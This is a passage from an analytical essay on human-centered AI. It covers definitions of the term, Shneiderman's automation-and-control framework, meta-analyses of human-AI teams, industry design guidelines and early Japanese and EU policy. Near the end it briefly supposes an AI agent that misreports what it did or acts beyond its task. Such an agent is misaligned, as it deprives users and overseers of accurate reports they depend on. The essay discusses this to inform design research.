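The literature on human-centered AI grew much faster than agreement about what the term meant. For *Defining Human-Centered AI* (2023), Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, in July 2022 for the phrase and its variants in titles, abstracts and keywords. They found 215 publications and kept 109 after reading them. About two-thirds of those 109 used the term without defining it. A later Scopus search returned 1,657 results, most of them published since 2019. The two searches probably used different methods, so the figures can't give a reliable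 growth rate, but the increase is too large for method alone to explain.

Schmager and colleagues tabulate nine definitions of human-centered AI, and the same system can meet some and fail others. Suppose a program reads X-rays more accurately than radiologists, and a hospital lets it work without them. The program fails the definition by Yvonne Rogers, an HCI researcher, who wants AI to enhance people's capacities "rather than replacing them through automation." It might well satisfy the European Commission's expert group, which asks for AI that serves the common good and improves human welfare. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, would want the program to take account of everyone around it and explain itself to people without expert knowledge. One part of Stanford's definition is that AI should draw inspiration from human beings, but whether the program does so would make no difference to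 the patient.

Some of the definitions share a source. In a 2019 definition, Wei Xu wants AI "to reflect the depth characterized by human intelligence," which closely follows the first goal in Li's essay. Schmager and colleagues also find two ideas in much of the literature, augmentation and human control over AI systems, and their review bases its own definition on them. Capel and Brereton's review proposes another. In 2025 Schmager and colleagues published a longer review, *Understanding Human-Centred AI*, which again tried to clarify the term.

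Both reviews also offer evidence about the distance between HCAI and alignment, though less than they seem to. Capel and Brereton included only work that mentions human-centered AI, human-centered machine learning or a variation of these terms. Schmager and colleagues admit that their search could have missed papers that express the same idea in other words. Either review would therefore leave out a paper on keeping advanced AI under human control if the paper didn't use the label. So the lack of an alignment theme in Capel and Brereton's map is good evidence that few alignment researchers called their work human-centered, but weaker evidence that the two groups had nothing in common. In one of the nine definitions, Andreas Holzinger even asks researchers "to align AI solutions with human values."

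### Is it a movement?

Some of HCAI's supporters have organized as a movement would, to change how others build AI. HCI International's *Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges* (2023) describes one such effort, which Shneiderman started and Ozlem Garibay and Brent Winslow led. The group held open sessions at two annual conferences, met privately to set priorities, ran a workshop and then published six challenges with recommendations for different audiences.

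Critics have asked what this would change. *Problematizing "Empowerment" in HCAI* (2023) argues that promises to empower users generally assume those users have already given up the choice to refuse AI. *Making Sense of the Human in Human-Centered AI* finds that prominent texts treat the "human" largely as an individual and neglect political life, where people disagree and make decisions together. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) argues that all AI involves human thinking, whatever its makers call it, and that hiding this makes it harder to put people at the center.

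HCAI makes few demands that a government or company could refuse. Its most common one, to augment people instead of replacing them, is too vague to show whether Etchemendy's bank complied. Supporters could answer that successful movements are often vague, and that environmentalists still count as a movement even though they disagree about nuclear power, for example. But environmental groups also make demands that can be refused, such as closing a particular mine.

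The people who founded the institutes and wrote the agendas could fairly be called a movement, but a much larger number of authors used the phrase "human-centered AI" without defining it, more as a keyword. Its vagueness also made it easy to adopt. A cloud computing executive, a liberal arts college and a European research network could all use it without agreeing on what to build.

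## What does Shneiderman's framework claim, and does it hold?

Ben Shneiderman gave human-centered AI a more definite claim by arguing that a well-designed system can be highly automated and still leave people in control. He made the case in three papers in 2020 and expanded them into a book, *Human-Centered AI*, in 2022. In his 1997 debate with Pattie Maes, he had defended user control against software that acts on its own, but he now saw control and automation as compatible.

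### From one scale to two

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described a ten-level scale for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the option before the computer carries it out, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. On this scale, more automation always means less human control. The US Society of Automotive Engineers later adopted a similar scale for self-driving cars, from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere.

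Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls the ten-level scale "mind-limiting" because it leads designers to think they must give up control to gain automation. He once believed in this trade-off himself. According to the lecture slides in his *Human-Centered AI* (2021), the 1986 edition of his interface design textbook recommended "balancing" automation and human control, but the 2016 edition recommended "ensuring" human control while increasing automation.

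Shneiderman proposed measuring automation and human control on separate axes. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both. Riding a bicycle and playing the piano involve a lot of control and little automation. Airbags and pacemakers are highly automated and leave people almost no control. Elevators and digital cameras are high on both, which is usually what he wants designers to aim for. He expects such systems to be "reliable, safe and trustworthy" and to improve people's performance dramatically.

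A phone camera sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands. The person previews the picture and chooses what to photograph and when. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the friend standing behind it, the person can tap the friend on the screen to refocus.

The example works because taking a photograph involves many decisions. The old trade-off remains for each one, since a person who lets the camera set the aperture gives up control of it. Shneiderman said much the same in an interview published by The Next Web (2022), where he explained that designers can automate some tasks heavily and leave people in control of "creative and personal preference tasks." His chart and Sheridan and Verplank's scale can both be right, because the chart describes a whole activity and the scale describes a single decision. His advice amounts to dividing the decisions well between people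 and machines, and the hard part is choosing which ones people should keep.

### Four designs for a pain pump

Patient-controlled analgesia pumps let people in severe pain, for example after surgery, give themselves medication. Shneiderman uses pain relief to show how one product could occupy each region of his chart.

The simplest design is a drip bag that delivers a fixed amount of morphine, with little automation and little control. An automatic dispenser would vary the dose according to the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. But the sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels.

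A third design gives the patient a trigger to squeeze when she wants another dose. To prevent an overdose, the pump does not respond to further squeezes for six to ten minutes after each dose, and it limits the total dose over one to four hours. Shneiderman counts this as high control with low automation.

His preferred design keeps the trigger and adds sensors and machine learning to choose a dose suited to the patient and her disease. It also explains to her why the pump limits the medication. Staff in a hospital control center monitor hundreds of pumps, respond to power failures and study the records to improve the next model. In a later talk, Shneiderman (2021) called this the "patient-guided & clinician-monitored system."

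This pump may well be safer than the third one, but it doesn't clearly give the patient more control. She can still ask for relief, but software now chooses the dose and clinicians can watch what she does. The hospital has most of the added control. A single axis for "human control" cannot show this because it doesn't specify whose control it measures.

Shneiderman acknowledged in 2020 that researchers still needed objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, a company can put its product in the best corner of the chart by claiming it belongs there.

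### When one side should have full control

Shneiderman thinks some products should be high on only one axis. An airbag has to inflate before a driver could approve it, so engineers should give the computer full control, test the design extensively and monitor it in use. People who play the piano or bake want to do it themselves, so automating the activity would defeat its purpose.

He also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His main example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed. The software relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed that it could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. Too much human control is also dangerous, which is why a breath-test lock stops a drunk driver from starting a car and a jet's thrust reversers engage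 only when a gauge in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground. Shneiderman regards deadly "human mistakes" as design failures.

Shneiderman separates necessary from excessive automation mainly by asking whether a person would have time to act and how well engineers understand the task. The two tests can conflict. In 2020 he listed defensive weapons among the systems that need full computer control because they must act fast, but in the same paper he blamed excessive autonomy for a Patriot missile system shooting down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq War. A year later he wrote that no weapons system should be fully autonomous, even where the case for autonomy in defense is strong. His chart shows designers that they have a choice, but it doesn't settle cases where acting too slowly and acting wrongly are both deadly.

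### Tools instead of teammates

The second 2020 paper is about how designers imagine the machine. According to the summary in Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2022), AI researchers have two goals, to imitate people and to make useful products. He values both but thinks designers make a mistake when they apply ideas from the first to the second and build a product that behaves like a person.

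He offers other models. A "supertool" extends a person's abilities, as a camera or a spelling checker does. A tele-operated device, such as a Mars rover or a surgical robot, performs distant or delicate tasks under a person's direction. A control center, like the one that monitors the pain pumps, lets a team supervise many machines or patients. An "active appliance," such as a dishwasher or thermostat, does its job once someone has set it.

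Shneiderman objects to calling computers teammates because only people can be legally and morally responsible for what happens. His slogan in *Human-Centered AI* (*Issues in Science and Technology*) is "Humans in the group; computers in the loop," which reverses the usual phrase "human in the loop." He thinks the usual phrase often implies grudging acceptance of human oversight. For older people who struggle with housework, he would rather build a small dishwasher into the dinner table than send a robot to clear the plates.

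These models discourage designers from giving a machine a false personality, but they don't guarantee that its user has control. Shneiderman classes the pacemaker as an active appliance, like the dishwasher, although a patient cannot stop a pacemaker the way a user can stop a dishwasher.

### Fifteen recommendations

Shneiderman did not expect good design to be enough. His third paper addresses the people who build, manage and regulate AI. *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists its 15 recommendations on a single page.

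Five of Shneiderman's recommendations are for engineering teams. He says teams should keep audit trails, adopt sound software workflows, test whether the system works, test it for bias and build interfaces that explain its results. The idea of an audit trail comes from aviation, where flight recorders help investigators find the cause of an accident, and Shneiderman wants a similar recorder in every robot.

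Shneiderman argues that organizations should develop a safety culture. Their leaders should commit to safety, hire and train people for it, and report failures and near misses. Internal boards should review problems and future plans, and organizations should follow industry standards.

The last five recommendations bring in outsiders: government regulators, accounting firms that audit AI systems, insurers that pay for failures, civil society groups, and professional and research bodies. An insurer, for instance, could refuse to cover a hospital's AI system until the hospital had tested it properly.

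Most of these practices already exist in other industries, which makes them easier to adopt than an abstract principle such as "respect human dignity." Their effectiveness also depends on who enforces them. Shneiderman concedes that commercial pressure may weaken a company's commitment to safety and that industry experts may dominate professional bodies. He sees the close relationship between auditors and their clients as an advantage because it makes clients more likely to take advice. But it could also make an auditor reluctant to fail a client.

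### What the experiments found

In *Three Fresh Ideas*, also published in 2020, Shneiderman expected later research to validate and refine his framework. No one has tested it as a whole, but many experiments have compared people working with AI against people or AI working alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. In October 2026 the same researchers released *AutoAnalysis*, a larger analysis that covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. For this second analysis, AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data.

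Both analyses use Hedges' g, which puts results from different tests on a common scale:

g ≈ (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. The full formula also corrects for small samples. A positive g means the combination did better than the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

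| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination compared with humans alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of human or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

People therefore did better with AI than without it, as Shneiderman predicted, but the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The gain over humans alone may be somewhat inflated, because both analyses found signs that small studies with large gains were overrepresented. The negative result in the 2026 analysis shrank to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments but remained statistically significant.

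Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that the outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both (effect size +0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One group of researchers used the same interface for two tasks on which the AI was 73% accurate. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so letting them decide gave a result four points lower than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

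Results also depended on the type of task. Combinations underperformed when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). They seemed to outperform when people created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), but there were too few results to rule out chance. The researchers hoped that generative AI would do better because it suits creative work, but the 2026 average is also negative. The encouraging result for people who are better than the AI doesn't clearly recur either. In the newer experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations beat humans by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the human was.

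In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. This gave people formal control, but that was often not enough to get the best result. Shneiderman could fairly reply that a suggestion with a yes-or-no choice is a poor version of what he proposed, closer to level 5 on the old scale than to a phone camera.

A better test would divide the work between the person and the AI. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis did this by a fixed plan, too few to support a conclusion. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better on both comparisons. This is the most favorable evidence for Shneiderman's approach, though it is weak. The researchers checked many features of the experiments without correcting for how many they checked, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers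 also audited only 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work.

Shneiderman wants people to master their work and take responsibility for it, as well as perform accurately. These experiments do not show whether people keep their skills over the years. Average accuracy can also hide rare, disastrous errors. A hospital might accept a slightly lower average if its staff caught those errors, but someone would have to show that they do, since people who are worse at a task overall may also be worse at its rare cases.

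### Can people control what they cannot judge?

Shneiderman argues against autonomous machines by citing a long line of research, which found that people who are unsure what a computer will do spend more effort monitoring it and often perform worse. The same research is a problem for his proposal, because the systems he prefers are also highly automated. A veto, a stop button and the final signature give a person little control if she can't tell when to use them.

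The people who judged hotel reviews could overrule the AI, but they were poor at spotting fakes. Expertise only partly protects against error, since wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. Time pressure weakens human control further. A physician who has time to check one AI-written discharge letter against the record may have to sign ten, which leaves her with only nominal control over the other nine.

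Shneiderman admits part of this in his 2020 paper. He lists as unsolved problems that people lose the skills they will need if automation fails, and that they struggle to stay alert when they seldom have to act.

Shneiderman's reply begins with the interface. He still favors direct manipulation, which lets users see what they are doing and undo it, over explaining a decision afterwards. For example, a bank could let mortgage applicants explore how its system decides instead of sending them a report on why it refused them.

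This works well when the user can recognize a good result. A photographer can see at once that a face is blurred and take another picture. The physician would find it harder to check a letter, because even an interface that links each sentence to the patient's record would not show that the letter leaves out a diagnosis.

Audit trails can help even when the user doesn't notice a problem at the time. Investigators can review the record after a failure or near miss and change the design or the training. This has made flying safer, but a plane crash is impossible to overlook, whereas the missing diagnosis may never be discovered, in which case no one will look up the letter in the log. Even a thorough investigation comes too late for the patient who was harmed.

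Independent oversight is the best part of the reply. Elevator passengers cannot inspect the cables, but they don't need to, because engineers and inspectors have done it for them. Similarly, an outside auditor could test a diagnostic system on thousands of old cases in which doctors eventually learned what was wrong. The auditor could then keep a bad system out of hospitals even if no physician could spot its errors in individual cases. But the auditor would hold that control, and the physician may have no more control over the system than a passenger choosing a floor has over the elevator.

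The auditor also needs cases with known answers. When no expert can reliably check the work, the auditor is in the same position as the user. Researchers working on scalable oversight are trying to solve this problem.

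## What did the companies' design guidelines ask for, and do they help?

Shneiderman addressed his recommendations mostly to organizations, from engineering teams to regulators. People who design a particular AI feature need more specific advice, such as what to tell new users or how to let them undo a mistake. Google, Microsoft, Apple and IBM published such advice in 2018 and 2019. Researchers have since learned a good deal about how designers use it and whether users like the results, but much less about whether the advice helps people do better work.

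### Google's People + AI Research group

Google announced its People + AI Research group, or PAIR, in July 2017, eight months before Li's essay in the *New York Times*. Wattenberg and Viégas (2017), in *PAIR*, named three audiences for the group's work: engineers, who needed better ways to understand the systems they were building; professionals such as doctors, farmers and musicians, who might use AI to extend their own work; and everyday users, for whom the group wanted to make AI inclusive.

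PAIR's first free tools, Facets Overview and Facets Dive, were for engineers, who have to debug a model's training data as well as its code. The tools display the data, so an engineer could notice that a collection of skin photographs includes few dark-skinned patients before anyone trains a model on it.

The group also promised guidelines for designers, and in 2019 it published the People + AI Guidebook. Its six chapters cover users' needs, data, the mental models people form of a system, explanation and trust, feedback and control, and errors. The Guidebook also has design patterns, case studies, a workshop kit and a glossary. It illustrates its advice with three imaginary apps, one each for running, identifying plants and learning.

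Some of the Guidebook explains basic machine learning to designers, including the trade-off between precision and recall. Suppose the plant app warns people about poisonous plants. Precision is the share of its warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of poisonous plants that it catches:

precision = correct warnings / all warnings

recall = correct warnings / all poisonous plants

If the developers make the app more sensitive, it will usually catch more poisonous plants but also give more false alarms. The right setting depends on how bad each kind of error is for the user, which designers can help to work out.

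### How Microsoft arrived at 18 guidelines

Microsoft's researchers presented their guidelines at CHI in May 2019. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) compares them with Google's and Apple's. It finds that Microsoft's set was the shortest and the only one whose creators explained how they had developed and evaluated it.

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) started from 168 recommendations in industry guidelines, public articles and academic papers. Three of the researchers grouped these into 35 concepts. The team then cut the list to 20 by removing concepts that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of AI ("establish that the bot is not human") or not specific to AI at all.

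Next, eleven members of the team each spent an hour looking for places where AI products followed or broke the guidelines. They adapted this method from heuristic evaluation, in which experts check an interface against a list of rules. They then merged overlapping guidelines, split those that combined several demands and dropped some that they could hardly find in any product, which left 18. One they dropped was the advice to be "especially conservative in the beginning," which they considered important for the underlying model but hard to observe in an interface.

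In the main study, 49 people with experience in HCI tested the guidelines on 20 popular products, two from each of ten categories such as e-mail, navigation and voice assistants. Each participant looked for examples of every guideline in one feature of a product they knew. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the researchers had 313 cases in which a product followed a guideline and 277 in which it broke one. In another 89 cases participants gave a neutral rating, and in 106 they thought the guideline did not apply.

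Finally, the researchers reworded nine guidelines, mostly because participants had confused them with one another. Eleven other experts compared the old and new versions and preferred the new wording for all but one. The final set follows the order in which a user is likely to need each guideline:

| Stage of use | Guidelines | What designers should do |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 1–2 | Tell people what the system can do and how often it may be wrong |
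| During use | 3–6 | Suit the person's task and surroundings, respect social norms and avoid reinforcing bias |
| When the system is wrong | 7–11 | Make it easy to summon, dismiss and correct, have it do less when it is unsure what the user wants, and explain what it did |
| Over time | 12–18 | Have it remember, learn and change cautiously, invite feedback, show what the user's actions will change, offer general settings and announce updates |

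Eight of the 18 correspond to principles in Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper on mixed-initiative systems, and Horvitz was one of the researchers.

The products in the study often failed to show users how well they worked or why they had done something. One participant had no idea why a shopping site was recommending an item to her. Participants disagreed more about bias. One thought a navigation app could not be biased, but another objected that a similar app assumed every user could walk at a healthy person's speed. Amershi and colleagues concluded that a more diverse group of evaluators would find more problems.

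The study is good evidence that designers can understand the guidelines and recognize them in many kinds of products. It did not measure whether products that follow them serve people better. The researchers recruited the 49 participants through mailing lists at a large software company, although 11 were interns from universities around the world.

### Four guidelines and a discharge letter

The program that drafts a hospital's discharge letters could follow several of these guidelines. To follow Guideline 2, it would show physicians how often it makes mistakes. If it performed like the system in the Stanford trial, it could display that physicians had reported omissions in 25 of 100 drafts, which is more useful than a notice that "AI can make mistakes."

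Under Guideline 10, a system should do less when it is unsure of the user's goal. If the program cannot tell whether the letter is for a family doctor or a rehabilitation clinic, it should ask the physician or draft only the parts that both recipients would need.

Guideline 9 is to make correction easy. When the physician changes "severe" to "moderate" in the description of a heart valve, the program could offer to correct every other sentence that relies on it. Guideline 11 is about explanation, so the designers could link each statement to the note it came from.

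This would help a physician who suspects something is wrong, but it wouldn't reveal a missing diagnosis. She would learn from the warning under Guideline 2 that omissions are common, but not whether this letter has one. Amershi and colleagues expected that high-risk fields, such as robot-assisted surgery, might need their own guidelines.

### How designers use the Guidebook

*Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) studied the use of the PAIR Guidebook through interviews with 31 people from 23 product teams at 14 organizations. Most of them were designers or product managers, and 16 worked at Google. Their products ranged from medical diagnosis to fraud detection.

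People used the Guidebook to teach themselves and their colleagues, as well as to make design decisions, the main use the researchers had expected to hear about. One person gave a talk based on it to perhaps 60 to 80 designers and product managers. Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own guidelines and used Google's as a benchmark. Others cited the Guidebook to win arguments, since engineers were more likely to accept a recommendation based on a published principle than one that sounded like a designer's taste.

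The Guidebook also helped some teams ask whether they were solving a real problem. One product manager described data scientists who had worked on predicting when a search had finished loading all its results. When the team studied users, it found that they cared only about the first three results.

Still, a major complaint was that the guidance came too late in the process. It helped people improve a product they had already decided to build, but did little to help them decide what to build. Several recalled projects that failed or that their companies canceled, and thought they should have spent more time defining the problem. One designer said that many of her projects came "pre-baked with machine learning," so she seldom got to ask whether they needed it.

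Many of those interviewed believed that the Guidebook had improved their products, but several found this difficult to measure. The researchers had looked for people who already used the Guidebook, so those interviewed were likely to be sympathetic. The PAIR group conducted the study, two of the researchers had helped develop Google's guidelines, and Google's legal department helped approve the paper. The criticisms are therefore more persuasive than the praise. The interviews are good evidence that guidelines can give designers more influence inside a company, which matters if engineers would otherwise make every decision.

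### Do users prefer products that follow the guidelines?

In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023), Microsoft's researchers went on to survey users about each of the 18 guidelines separately, with 1,300 participants from an online marketplace for paid tasks. Participants read short descriptions of two imaginary office products, one that followed the guideline and one that broke it. In the survey on bias, for example, one search engine showed doctors and chief executives of different genders and skin colors, and the other showed no women or people of color.

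Each participant rated both products on qualities such as usefulness and trust, then chose one. The researchers also varied how well the AI worked. Half the descriptions said the AI made some mistakes but worked well "most of the time," and the others said only that it "sometimes" worked well.

Two of the surveys failed because participants did not see the intended difference. One tested Guideline 2, which is about making clear to users how well a system works. The product that followed the guideline offered "designs you might like," and the other offered "designs you will like." Of 60 participants, 22 noticed no difference, and 20 noticed the wording but did not take it as a sign of how well the product worked. This suggests that mild hedging, which many products rely on, is a poor way to warn people about errors.

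In the other 16 surveys, 904 of the 1,043 participants who passed an attention check, or 87%, preferred the product that followed the guideline. Because each survey used a different product or feature, the researchers warn against using the results to rank the guidelines.

The ratings were less uniform than the preferences. Li and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in ratings came from following the guideline, counting 2% as a small effect and 26% as a large one. In the survey on bias, following the guideline accounted for about 30% of the variation in trust ratings. In another comparison, 55 of 64 people preferred a presentation coach with an exact description of what it could do to one with a vague promise, but none of the differences in their ratings was statistically significant.

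Following one guideline can create a problem under another, and some people had good reasons for preferring the product that violated a guideline. When one e-mail program held back notifications while the user was busy, most participants liked it, but a few wanted to decide for themselves or did not want software to track what they were doing. In another survey, a writing program told users "You made a mistake" instead of politely suggesting a change, and some took its bluntness as a sign that it was more competent.

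The result for explanations is the most worrying. Of 65 participants, 64 preferred the product that offered to explain what it had done, and the offer increased their trust, even though the description never included the explanation itself. Li and colleagues point out that people might trust a system merely because an explanation is available, however uninformative it is. Similarly, readers of discharge letters liked AI-written and physician-written narratives equally well, although the AI-written ones contained more errors. A company that judged its explanations only by users' trust could produce explanations that persuade people without helping them find mistakes.

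The surveys measured reactions to a written description, and those reactions might change with real use. How well the AI was said to work made little difference to most of the results, but the researchers suspect that one sentence about mistakes cannot reproduce the frustration of experiencing them. Participants were also more favorable to AI than the American public. The evidence supports the guidelines as a way to make products people want, at least on first impression, but it does not establish that those products help people make better decisions.

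Li and colleagues also looked for effects on the average user, but people differ in how they approach new technology. *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021) examines those differences among the same 1,043 participants. A later experiment tested whether adapting AI to such differences affects people's actual work.

### A field experiment in drug sales

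Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: A Field Experiment*, studied salespeople at a multinational pharmaceutical company. They classified the salespeople by cognitive style as "adaptors," who like to improve things within existing rules, or "innovators," who prefer to change the rules. One group got an AI system, along with work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives suited to each person's style. A second group got the AI system without this tailoring, and a control group worked as usual.

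*AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, reports that salespeople with the tailored AI arrangement booked 40% more meetings with doctors and other decision-makers and sold 16% more. Those with the standard arrangement booked 20% fewer meetings and sold 20% less. Judging from login records, tailoring changed how people used the AI, which explained part of the gain. Interviews and other qualitative evidence suggested that the standard arrangement left people confused about their roles.

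This is stronger evidence than a survey because the researchers measured what people did in their jobs. The losses are as important as the gains. A company that just gives its staff a capable AI can make them less productive.

The experiment is weak evidence for the guidelines, though. The researchers changed the work around the AI more than anything on the screen, and they changed four things together, so the main comparison cannot show which mattered. They cite Shneiderman's book but neither Microsoft's guidelines nor the PAIR Guidebook. The experiment instead supports the older idea, common to HCI and human-centered computing, that designers should study people and their work before introducing a system.

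The experiment also took place in one company and measured success by sales. More sales are good for the company and probably for the salespeople, but could be bad for patients if doctors prescribe an expensive drug that works no better than a cheap one. A value sensitive designer would count those patients as indirect stakeholders and want to know what happened to them.

### IBM, generative models and agents

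IBM's guidance started from ethics as much as from interface design. "Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence" (2018), a short guide for designers and developers, listed accountability, explainability, fairness, users' rights over their data and "value alignment." IBM used "value alignment" to mean that designers should fit a system to the norms and values of the people who use it. AI risk researchers were using the same phrase for the problem of giving a very capable machine the right goals. Designers could investigate users' values through interviews, but that would not solve the problem the researchers had in mind.

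Generative AI made some of the older advice harder to follow. Users can compare a navigation app's route with a map, but a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and there may be no single correct answer. In "Design Principles for Generative AI Applications" (2024), Justin Weisz and colleagues at IBM offered six principles for such systems. Three adapt familiar advice on responsible design, mental models and appropriate trust. The other three cover handling varied outputs, letting people create with the system, and preparing them for imperfect results. The team revised the principles with practitioners' help and tried them on real applications, much as Microsoft had done.

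The principle on trust addresses a problem Li and colleagues had found. Designers should sometimes discourage people from relying on a system, for instance by prompting them to check an answer before using it. This goes further than adding the word "might," but it still depends on the user being able to check.

In September 2026, Microsoft's web page for designers, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, still presented the original 18 guidelines, with a library of examples and a workbook to help teams decide which to apply first. By then, PAIR researchers had shifted to working on ways to steer language models.

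Four of the researchers behind Microsoft's guidelines, including Amershi and Horvitz, helped write "Challenges in Human-Agent Communication" (2024), a paper about AI agents, which can use other software to carry out a task in many steps. The paper describes twelve problems, including how to let the user know what the agent is about to do, what it is doing now, whether it reached the goal and whether it changed anything else along the way. For example, someone who asks an agent to free up disk space would want to know if it had deleted the only copy of her photographs. The paper calls for new guidelines to deal with these problems but does not claim to provide them.

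Other researchers have written guidelines for people who use AI instead of those who design it. *What Should I Do?* (2026) advises software developers on using AI responsibly. A year after writing the advice, the researchers asked other developers about it to see whether it still applied, and kept all of it. Designers of chatbots and agents could use a similar test, because their products also change quickly.

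### Products, users and errors

The 2019 guidelines suit products that do only a few things, such as a step counter, because a designer can tell people what they do. Nobody can write a complete list of what a general chatbot does. It may draft a contract, discuss a rash and write a program in one afternoon, and be reliable at only some of these tasks.

The guidelines also assume that the designer knows who the user is. This is reasonable for a music app, where a listener who dislikes a song can skip it. But the discharge letter affects a patient who never sees the controls, and the drug company's AI affects patients who may not know it exists. Amershi and colleagues raised a related concern that a system could follow the guidelines on social norms and bias and still have serious effects on people's lives or livelihoods.

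Finally, much of the advice about errors, such as letting users dismiss a bad suggestion or correct a wrong word, works only if users notice the error. Explanations can help them notice, but only if the explanations are accurate and users know enough to judge them.

None of Microsoft's guidelines deals directly with a system that misleads its user or acts beyond its task. The researchers had removed a guideline about telling people that a bot is not human, because it applied only to some products. Guideline 10 has a system do less when it is uncertain, but this works only if the system can detect its uncertainty. Guideline 17 gives users settings for what the system monitors and how it behaves, on the assumption that the system will follow them. The paper on agents comes closer, since it discusses how users can learn about side effects, but it mostly treats this as a communication problem.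 An agent that misreported what it had done would need a different remedy.

There was little reason to cover such behavior in 2019. The guidelines were for products people already used, and a music recommender that picks the wrong song is not hiding anything. Amershi and colleagues also chose advice that a designer could check by inspecting the interface. They left out decisions that engineers make when building the model, and hoped designers and model developers would later work on those together.

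Yildirim and colleagues found little sign of that four years later. Most of the people they interviewed worked with models that others had already trained, and they used the chapter on data least. Of the 20 without a management role, only three had helped collect data for a model's initial training. Designers could change how a system presented its answers, but they seldom had a say in the training that alignment researchers were trying to improve.

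## How did "human-centric" AI enter international policy between 2019 and 2021?

Governments began using the term human-centered AI within about a year of Li's essay, usually as "human-centric." Between March and June 2019, Japan, an expert group advising the European Union, the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy democracies) and the G20 group of large economies all issued principles for AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law in April 2021, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation that November, but only the EU law is binding. The EU's experts also argued over whether official guidance should discuss AI far more capable than any that existed, and they cut most of their draft text about it.

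### Japan's human-centric society

In 2016 Japan's government adopted "Society 5.0," its vision of a human-centric society that uses AI, robots and sensors to deal with problems such as an aging population and a shortage of workers. The Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, published in March 2019, sets out how people, companies and schools would have to change to achieve this vision. Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo chaired the 25-member council that drafted it. The vice-chair ran Sony's computer science laboratories, and other members came from Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and the Japan Medical Association. An earlier review council had done preparatory work in eight sessions in 2018. Maruyama later studied the minutes of those sessions in *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision*.

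Under the first of the seven principles, the "Human-Centric Principle," AI must not infringe the rights guaranteed by Japan's constitution and international standards. It should expand people's abilities, and people must decide for themselves how to use it. The council also wanted education to keep people from depending on AI too much or using it to manipulate others.

Li had asked for AI that enhances people instead of replacing them. The Japanese council thought AI could expand human abilities both by taking over some work and by helping with the rest. That makes sense in a country with too few workers, but it means a hospital could replace some of its staff and still call its AI human-centric.

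The principles placed few demands on AI developers. One principle was that the government should remove regulations that hindered AI development, and the council wanted countries to share their principles in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework." The council discussed privacy, cyberattacks and the concentration of wealth, but not the possibility of AI escaping human control, although one member, Hiroshi Yamakawa, led an effort to build artificial general intelligence modeled on the brain.

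### Two definitions in Brussels

The European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked its 52 members for ethics guidelines first and policy advice second. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission wanted guidelines because so many governments and organizations were issuing principles that companies in the EU's single market could not tell which to follow.

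The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in December 2018 and the final guidelines on April 8, 2019. The two documents define "human-centric" differently. In the draft's glossary, a human-centric approach makes human values "the primary consideration" and treats AI as a means of increasing citizens' well-being. The final definition rests on fundamental rights and human dignity, and also covers the natural environment, other living beings and future generations.

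The same system can meet one definition and not the other. Suppose a program writes better discharge letters than physicians do for most patients but worse ones for the elderly. It might satisfy the first definition by increasing overall well-being, yet fail the second by violating elderly patients' right to equal treatment. But the change in definition was smaller than it looks, because the draft's first chapter was already about fundamental rights.

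The final guidelines list seven requirements. The first, human agency and oversight, is closest to what HCI researchers had been asking for. The others cover technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, effects on society and the environment, and accountability. A checklist turns each requirement into questions for developers. According to the European Commission, organizations tested the checklist until December 2019, and the group released a final version in July 2020.

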